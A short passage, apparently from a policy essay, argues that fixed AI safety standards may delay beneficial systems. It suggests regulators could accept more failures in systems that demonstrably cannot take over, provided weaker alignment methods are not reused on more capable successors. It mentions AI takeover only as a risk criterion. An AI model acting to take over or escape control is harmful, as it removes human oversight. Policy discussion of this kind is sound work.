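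If the defences work, a fixed safety standard may delay systems that could cure diseases or help small companies repair their software, while adding little safety. Regulators could accept more failures in a system that demonstrably cannot take over, provided that its developer did not use the same weaker alignment methods on the next system, which might be able to take over.
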